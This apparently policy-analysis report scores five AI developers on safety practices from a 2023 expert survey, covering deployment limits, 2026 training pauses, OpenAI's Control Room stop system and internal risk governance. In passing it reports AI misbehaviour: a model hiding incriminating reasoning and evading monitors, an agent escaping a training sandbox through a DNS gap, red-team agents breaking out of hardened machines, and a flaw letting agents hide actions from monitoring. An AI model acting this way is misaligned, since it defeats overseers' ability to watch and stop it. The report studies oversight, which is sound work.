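Seven of the 51 survey respondents (13.7%) disagreed with the statement on open release, six of them "somewhat". The survey did not collect their reasons, but the wording may explain some of the disagreement. Under the statement, labs should not open-source powerful models "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently ...", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Respondents who think such proof is impossible might have read this as a ban, while those who think openness should be the default might have wanted the burden to fall on people who favor restrictions. Schuett and colleagues changed the item's title from "No open-sourcing" to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misconceptions.

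Mean scores were 1.24 among lab staff, 1.36 among academics and 1.27 in civil society, so the split doesn't appear to be between labs and everyone else. Lab staff supported API-only release less (1.08) than academics (1.44) or civil society (1.50), but these groups are small and the differences were not significant.

OpenAI came closest to the demonstration the statement describes when, before publishing gpt-oss, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. This sets a useful precedent, but the test covered only the methods OpenAI tried, and people who download the model have years to find better ones.

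### Why alignment techniques can hardly be scored

The "state-of-the-art" standard depends on the developers' own techniques, so it changes as those techniques improve. The company with the best techniques meets it even if those techniques are inadequate for its models. A company slightly behind fails it, even though its model may be safer because it is less capable.

Outsiders also see little of what developers do. A company may publish a training method without saying whether it used the method on the model it sells, and the most effective methods may be trade secrets.

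Monitoring results, like monitoring methods, are hard to judge. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better behaviour or worse detection could explain the difference. OpenAI reported in the same safety overview that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra could also sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, which may well be right. But using the flag counts to compare the models' alignment requires assuming that the monitors missed roughly the same share of bad behaviour in both.

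All five developers are therefore marked "not observable" for this practice, even though some publish far more alignment research than others.

### Adoption levels

No developer scores 3, because press accounts of these restrictions mostly repeat what the companies announced. Defenders' complaints confirm that models refuse requests but not that the restrictions work as the companies describe.

Google DeepMind's score of 2 for staged deployment is generous because it is based on experimental releases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released to users before its model card was published. The EU Code requires xAI to have safeguards and monitoring, but staged access is only one possible safeguard. The API scores cover each developer's flagship model, and the survey's softer wording makes this statement easy to meet.

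| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.80 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Four describe safeguards on their models; xAI has the EU Code duty |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 1.75 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did this | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Three publish misuse they caught; Meta's framework commits to monitoring; xAI has the EU Code duty |
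| State-of-the-art alignment techniques | 1.75 | Not recorded | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | Outsiders cannot tell which techniques a developer used or whether better ones existed |
| Know-your-customer checks | 1.35 | OpenAI listed them among its best practices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | OpenAI verifies Daybreak users; Anthropic limits who can use Mythos; the rest have made no such commitment |
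| Staged deployment | 1.33 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Anthropic and OpenAI held back their strongest hacking features; Google uses experimental releases |
| No unsafe open release | 1.25 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Anthropic publishes no weights; OpenAI and Google test the open models they publish; Meta's framework limits release of high-risk models; xAI has opened older models without a comparable test |
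| Release through an API only | 1.19 | Not recorded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All five keep the weights of their flagship models private |

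## Pausing and slowing development

Restricting and monitoring users only helps once a model exists, but a developer can act earlier by stopping a training run or delaying the next one. Respondents to the 2023 survey wanted developers to pause when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.61), and to have and practise an emergency response plan (1.65). There was less support for slowing development in ordinary times, whether by increasing the computing power of the largest training runs only gradually (1.16) or by not deploying models far more capable than any existing one (0.64).

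Lab staff supported pausing less than other respondents did (about 1.4 against 1.9), which is unsurprising because a pause would hurt the labs. They were slightly more supportive than the others on capability jumps (0.9 against 0.4). Schuett and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant.

### How the pause pledges changed

The survey's statement called for a pause whenever capabilities are dangerous enough, but developers mostly promised in their safety frameworks to pause only if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Stelling and colleagues treat that narrower promise as a basic part of any framework, to be used when a developer cannot meet its own standard of protection.

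| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: no pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor |
| OpenAI | December 2023: only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | April 2025: "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
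| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if protections are not ready in time | September 2025: some protections depend on other developers adopting them too |
| Meta | February 2025: "stop development" if a model crosses the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | 2026: among the four developers whose pledges the Future of Life Institute considers weakened or void |
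| xAI | None of its own | None of its own |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception to its pledge to pause only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under version 3.0, ordinary competition is enough, because the pledge applies only if the company has a significant lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the new condition in February 2026. The company's chief executive has since written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pledge would therefore seldom apply, and it would lapse in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

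OpenAI's exception is narrower. Before lowering its requirements, the company has to confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The same 2025 framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had worked out what protections the model needed, a clause that became relevant in August 2026.

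All five developers also promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. None of them appears to have formally withdrawn this promise. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a company can avoid having to stop by setting them high. xAI relies entirely on this promise, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

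The institute's reviewers argued that the revisions had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. That may explain the criticism's tone, but Stelling and colleagues also found most frameworks vague on pausing and on who has the final say.

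### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest version of the developers' case on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Participants in the 2023 workshop had predicted this kind of reasoning. They listed "incentives to race" among the obstacles to good practice and summarised the reasoning as "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will".

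StanislavKrym (2026) posted an extract from the essay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers, supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if your own company builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping for good would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

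A temporary pause is a different bet. Suppose it raises the company's own chance of success from p to p + g, but a rival, whose chance is q, takes the lead during the pause with probability r. Pausing is worthwhile if

(1 − r)(p + g) + rq > p

which simplifies to

(1 − r)g > r(p − q)

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the leading company stays ahead and 60% if a rival overtakes it, and that a pause would raise the first figure by a modest 5 percentage points. The pause is then worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the lead is below 20%. So the developers' argument that pausing risks losing the lead is much stronger against an indefinite stop than against a delay of a few weeks by the leading company.

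The result also depends heavily on p − q, the company's estimate of how much more careful it is than its rivals. If the leaders of several companies each believe theirs is the most careful, they will all keep going for the same reason, and at least some of them will be wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a related objection to what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", his hope that Anthropic's good practices will spread to competitors. Leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up everyone else. Thezvi thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

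### What the companies stopped in 2026

After loosening their pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped more work in the second half of 2026 than they had ever publicly reported stopping.

| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its models' breaches of other organisations during tests |
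| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a Critical model |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Six to eleven days, until 1 October | An agent that got out of a training sandbox on 20 September |
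| OpenAI, from late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei; a higher standard for security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Weak detection of misuse |

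The companies made all of these decisions themselves. The only government-ordered halt was the US Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 in June.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both reasons for the August pause. The company stopped the reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) it uses to prepare models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. The pause is the closest any developer has come to the survey's statement, because a dangerous capability was one of the reasons for it.

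It was also the first test of OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had defined suitable protections. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest, then released the model in early September. OpenAI kept its promise if those controls amounted to suitable protections, but outsiders can't easily judge that because the company wrote the standard and decided whether it had met it.

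The September pause was broader but shorter. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) described how an agent used a gap in the sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. The training run already penalised the model for escape attempts. OpenAI decided not to restart the run and planned a new one with more alignment measures. ChatGPT and the public API kept running throughout. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to a different set of incidents.

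OpenAI's September pause is worth taking seriously despite its length because the company used it to change its systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new research environments with no connection to the internet. When the company had its own agents attack these environments, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found unexpected routes to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

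OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributed the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. The commercial loss was limited, since OpenAI released the next version 50 days after the press reported the decision.

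Anthropic's summer measures attracted less attention. According to Qianlong, the company froze the configuration of some training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

### How much a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's November decision differs from the others because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will postpone it again if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and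 was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

Outsiders can't check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, argued that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing. The article accepted that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. METR's team inside Anthropic would be well placed to settle the question.

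Even a genuine delay may not slow Anthropic much. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the lost time. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving at twice last year's speed would have to pause for half the year to return to last year's pace, and a six-week delay lasts about an eighth of a year.

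Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and safety research overlaps with capabilities research because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

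### Calls for everyone to slow down

Pausing together would address the argument against pausing alone. Schuett and colleagues asked in 2023 whether coordinated pausing was feasible. Two respondents suggested that developers adopt "merge and assist" clauses, under which a company would stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI and help it instead.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind indicated he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these statements would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on the same verifiable terms. No company promised to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

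The Hugging Face attack increased interest in slowing development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August commentary, thezvi attributed much of the disagreement to how fast people expected AI to advance without intervention. People who expect slow progress see little reason to give anything up. Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei's September essay proposed that democratic governments and industry work together on the pace of development, and it proposed coordination with China while keeping export controls. A company could not introduce either of these alone.

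His November essay is more specific about what the law should require. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. An authority could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without adequate safety and security. States could go further than the federal rules in many areas, and companies that followed the rules could still be liable for negligence.

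The power to block training closely resembles the pause clause that Anthropic loosened in February, except that a regulator would enforce it on all developers. That would remove the objection about less careful rivals, at least within the United States. The essay is therefore consistent with Anthropic's explanation for the change, that some commitments make sense only if others share them, but it doesn't show that a unilateral pledge was useless in the meantime.

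Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collected criticism from the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei worried about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also argued that rules aimed at the largest developers would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. This second objection is weaker, because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The concern about officials is stronger, because an authority that can stop training could do so for political reasons. The proposal depends on a clear procedure to prevent this.

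On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead called for a cap on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A cap on intelligence would need an agreed way to measure it, which is harder than measuring a waiting period.

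By early December, no company had announced a general halt. OpenAI was training and releasing models again. Anthropic was still holding off on its next pretraining run and on the general release of new frontier models, although it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic found some unreleased models harder to control and thought that some might never reach the public. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Its releases fit the developers' argument that a rival will keep going while others slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models in that period, so their restraint did not leave the market to Google.

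### Emergency response plans

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could not find any public information about emergency response plans. The survey's statement on these plans was that developers should practise switching off systems, overriding their outputs or restricting access.

OpenAI has since described the most detailed mechanism. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier. The software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before each response, and Control Room refuses if someone has stopped the job. A second model monitors each frontier model during training and can order a stop. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it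 is working again. OpenAI already applied that last rule to frontier research in November and planned to extend it to other work within days.

Blocking everything during a failure is a sensible design because an attacker or a misbehaving model gains nothing by knocking the system out. The speed of the final step matters less than it seems. In the September incident, up to 18 minutes passed before a human reviewer stepped in, so a 35-second stop would have added about 3% to the total. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. The weakness that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, is therefore more worrying than the 35-second stop time.

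Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems but not its customers' use of released models. For released models, the closest thing to a public test was Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 after the government's order. Airlines and nuclear plants hold drills for emergencies, but no AI developer has published the results of a drill in which staff practised shutting down a misbehaving model. The incidents of 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic real practice, but it is better to find the faults in a plan during a drill.

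### Gradual scaling and capability jumps

Unlike a pause, gradual scaling lets development continue but limits each training run to slightly more computing power than the last. This makes a dangerous ability less likely to appear without warning. No developer has promised to limit the growth of its training runs.

Anthropic's 2023 policy came nearest. It required tests for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. If a new run uses G times as much as the previous one, the number of such checkpoints is the whole-number part of

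log G / log 4

A run ten times as large would have one checkpoint, and a run 100 times as large would have three. The rule required more checkpoints as the company scaled up, but did not limit how far it could scale. Anthropic's delay to pretraining doesn't limit scale either, because the run can still be any size when it starts in January.

The computing power used in a training run is also an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities. Developers get large gains from reinforcement learning and better methods, as METR's finding about Anthropic's speed suggests, and a rule based only on computing power would miss many of them. The survey's other statement, on avoiding capability jumps, does not have this problem because it concerns what the model can do.

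That statement drew the most disagreement of all 50, and the events of 2026 help explain why. Anthropic's Mythos was far ahead of other models at finding software flaws. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's account that the company held it back from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. Read strictly, the statement would have required Anthropic to wait until another developer had a comparable model. Waiting would not have made the public any safer from that second developer, and it would have left defenders less time to fix the flaws Mythos could find. But releasing a model far ahead of the rest leaves everyone unprepared for what it can do.

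Fable 5's safeguards and the limits on access to Mythos address the danger without a rule on capability jumps. Anthropic imposed them because of what Mythos could do, not how far ahead it was. OpenAI likewise restricted Astra because of what it could do, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 was about that model's behaviour.

Pausing releases can also conflict with avoiding large jumps in capability. If a company stops releasing models for months while its research continues, its next model will be further ahead of the last one. Anthropic's suspension of general releases could have this effect unless the company releases new models in stages.

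### Adoption levels

Anthropic and OpenAI score 2 for pausing because they describe their own pauses in some detail. OpenAI's August pause fits the survey's statement best. Anthropic's score is more generous because its pauses followed incidents or a change of standard rather than a newly detected capability. The other three score 1 for making the Seoul promise. Four developers are marked "weakened" based on the reviewers' finding, even if they later paused.

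The emergency response scores measure whether a developer has a plan, not whether it practises the plan. OpenAI's score is based on Control Room. The other developers score 1 because of their duties under SB 53.

| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency response plan | 1.65 | No public information found | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OpenAI describes a system for stopping models; the rest have framework duties under SB 53; none reports a drill |
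| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.61 | Feasibility of coordinated pausing was an open question | 2, weakened | 2, weakened | 1, weakened | 1, weakened | 1 | Two reported pauses in 2026; the rest have the Seoul promise; four loosened their own pledges |
| Gradual scaling | 1.16 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No developer limits the growth of its training runs |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 0.64 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Developers restrict models for specific dangers, not for being far ahead of others |

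## Internal risk governance and public statements

Nearly every halt in 2026 depended on someone inside a company deciding to stop. Ten of the 2023 survey's statements concern how developers organise such decisions and what they tell the public about risk.

Respondents most strongly supported having a significant fraction of employees work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities, and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it (both 1.69). Nobody disagreed with the staffing statement. Support was lower for a board risk committee (1.39), a chief risk officer (1.38), an internal audit team (1.29) and enterprise risk management (1.00). Among the four statements about communication, support was highest for publishing an alignment strategy (1.50), followed by explaining how the company makes high-stakes decisions (1.38), publishing views on the risks of AGI (1.37) and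 avoiding hype when releasing models (1.18).

The differences in score between the committee, the officer and the audit team are too small to be meaningful, given standard errors of 0.13 to 0.18. About one in ten of those asked about the committee or the officer answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues attribute the low score for enterprise risk management partly to their own wording. They gave two technical standards as examples and suspect that many respondents did not recognise them.

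### Risk-takers, overseers and auditors

Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. This arrangement assigns risk-taking, oversight and auditing to different people. One survey respondent suggested that AI developers adopt this model, known as the Three Lines of Defense.

Suppose a developer has built a model that is unusually good at hacking. The research and product teams want to release it, and they are responsible for testing it and building its safeguards. The chief risk officer, who builds nothing herself, reviews the teams' evidence, asks for more if it is insufficient, and can tell the chief executive that the safeguards are too weak. Internal auditors, who take no part in the decision, check months later whether the teams ran the tests they reported and whether the risk officer read the results. The auditors report to the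 board, so a chief executive who dislikes their findings cannot suppress them. The board's risk committee hears from both the officer and the auditors, so it doesn't have to rely on the people who wanted the release.

The separation fails if one person holds two of these roles. A risk officer who approves releases makes decisions that someone else needs to check, and an auditor who reports to the chief executive has a reason to be lenient with her.

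Enterprise risk management connects these people through a system in which the company lists its risks, makes someone responsible for each one and compares them. Ordinary versions mainly protect the company, for example from lawsuits and losses. Under the survey's statement, the system should focus on the company's impact on society.

### Governance scores in the safety frameworks

The survey had found no risk committee, risk officer or internal audit team at the labs, and by October 2025 what the companies had put in writing was only slightly better. Across the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic (75%) described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit.

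| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% or more | 75% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
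| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Most developers describe how they decide whether to release a model, but few describe anyone independent who could object to the decision or check it afterwards.

Risk governance is also where companies could most easily improve by copying each other. A company that matched the best framework on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, and this 55-point gap is the largest of the four areas. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would earn only 39%, 22 points above the median. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that nobody may yet know how to measure some AI risks well, whereas risk officers and auditors already exist in other industries and AI companies only have to adopt them.

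Some of the best governance scores came from companies further from the frontier. G42 scored 90% for a management risk committee, which the other eleven companies lacked or barely mentioned, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for board oversight. These companies may find such commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

### Who can stop a release

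The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 2026, including newer frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta than the ones scored above.

| Developer | Who decides | Who advises | Who can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Internal teams give feedback | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases |
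| OpenAI | The company's leadership | The Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | No board committee named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The board, whose power over releases is not stated |
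| xAI | Not stated | Owners of particular risks | Nobody named |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge them, and the 2026 version of the policy seems to require both. As a partial remedy, the policy lets staff report the officer's own conduct to a board member.

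The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, sit above the officer and the chief executive. The trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, although a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. Both bodies receive each risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and the institute found it unclear whether either could veto the decision. But if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose, both must approve the report. The extra check is sensible because Anthropic used the same argument about competitors to loosen its pause pledge.

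OpenAI staff compile a report on a model's capabilities for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. For GPT-5, the group concluded that the version that reasons before answering had reached the High capability level, so OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before releasing it. Staff then documented those safeguards in a second report, and outside testers tried to break them. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without the group, and the institute wants the company to remove that power.

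One respondent to the 2023 survey proposed controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance process had found potentially harmful. At OpenAI, that protection depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse the leadership's decisions. This is the strongest written power held by any board committee at the five developers. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and held shares in it worth about $130 billion after a restructuring in October 2025. The committee's members therefore have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a personal stake would create, because they oversee the safety of a company whose value funds their own charity.

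OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, so objections can succeed there. The leadership agreed with the researchers in that case, however, and a release that the leadership wanted and the advisers opposed would be a harder test.

Google DeepMind has become less open about its decisions. An earlier version of its framework named three councils that would review its plans, including an AGI Safety Council. The September 2025 version replaced them with the "appropriate governance function", and the April 2026 version kept that wording. The institute could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes.

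Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Its April 2026 framework names the decision-makers and makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessment. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who can also approve releases. Meta is also preparing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework. Every report would go to the Chief AI Officer, among others, so employees might reasonably hesitate to complain about that officer.

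xAI doesn't state who makes the decision. Its framework leaves room to release a model whose benchmark results indicate a risk, on the grounds that the expected benefits may be greater.

### Whether existing boards and officers are enough

A developer could reply that it needs none of these new bodies, since every company has a board and large companies also have lawyers and compliance departments. Adding a risk officer might slow decisions and give someone a title without changing who holds power. Stelling and colleagues also accept that published frameworks may leave out internal procedures that work well.

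The reply is strong against a demand for particular job titles but weaker on independence. A board that gets all its information from executives who want to release a model will rarely hear the best case against the release. Established corporate governance also did not produce good frameworks by itself. Microsoft (25%) and Amazon (21%) scored lower on risk governance than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are much younger companies, although this may partly reflect how little Microsoft and Amazon wrote down.

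According to the institute, an ordinary for-profit company may be legally required to put shareholders' returns first even when its activities endanger others. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. Google DeepMind and Meta have no such structure. xAI gave up a similar status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court in May 2025, before the change became public. Existing boards are least convincing as a safeguard at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because their directors have the weakest legal grounds for choosing safety over profit.

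The EU Code of Practice offers a reasonable compromise. Its signatories must assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They must also make a member of management responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the process works. A company can give these roles to existing employees, provided they are different people with the time and information to do the work.

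Four of the five developers have signed that part of the Code. All five have signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent board committee and an internal team that checks controls. Google DeepMind and xAI have therefore formally accepted duties that their own frameworks barely mention. The Code entitles EU officials to see records of these roles, so the two companies may have documented them without telling the public.

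Companies also differ in how far they have implemented their frameworks. OpenAI told the institute that it was still implementing its framework a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta reported that their implementation was substantially complete, and Google DeepMind reported that its implementation was fully complete. These answers are hard to compare, because a framework that names fewer people and procedures is easier to implement in full.

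The case for the three bodies still rests on analogy with other industries. The survey measured what experts thought developers should do, and there is no evidence yet that AI developers with a risk officer or an audit team have fewer accidents. But the incidents of 2026 included the kind of failure that auditors look for, when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach weeks before it told the Australian government. An audit team could have tested beforehand whether such a report would reach someone with the authority to act, though it would not have prevented the breach.

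### Safety staff

The institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported more than ten. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, and named the two people in charge. Anthropic and Meta named their teams. None of the five developers scored here gave a number, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

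A safety team of 200 is a fifth of a company with 1,000 employees but only 4% of one with 5,000, so Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff to safety and related work in November is hard to interpret without its total headcount. Companies could also define safety staff differently. Some staff build filters against misuse of today's products, while others study how to control models that don't exist yet. A developer that counted only the second group would report a much smaller share.

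Spending on outside research is easier to find. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. These figures show little about how a developer divides its own workforce.

### Published alignment strategies

According to the 2023 survey, labs had recently become more open about their alignment strategies. Three of the five developers have since published much more about theirs.

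Google DeepMind's statement is the most technical. In April 2025, its safety team described how it would prevent severe harm from AI that performs about as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. The team focused on people misusing a model and on the model itself pursuing the wrong goals. To guard against wrong goals, it proposed training the model to behave well and adding security in case the training fails. Before a release, the company would use evidence to argue either that the model can't cause severe harm or that the company's controls would catch any attempt.

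OpenAI has published five principles, including human control and defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in case one fails. It has also explained that it avoids training models on their written reasoning because this could teach them to hide their intentions. The company later found that it had accidentally trained some released models this way to a limited extent. It fixed and reported the problem, and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Because OpenAI had published the principle, outsiders could understand why the mistake mattered.

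In 2023, Anthropic described six lines of research and three scenarios, in which alignment turns out to be easy, hard or close to impossible. In 2026, it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for reducing risk.

The institute found no explicit strategy at any of the three for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and its reviewers gave no developer more than a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers applied a much stricter test than the survey's, which asked only that developers publish their strategies. Meta told the institute that its safety framework was its plan. The framework covers loss of control, but it replaced an earlier promise to stop development at the critical threshold with a promise to continue with mitigations.

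### Risk statements, hype and unpublished research

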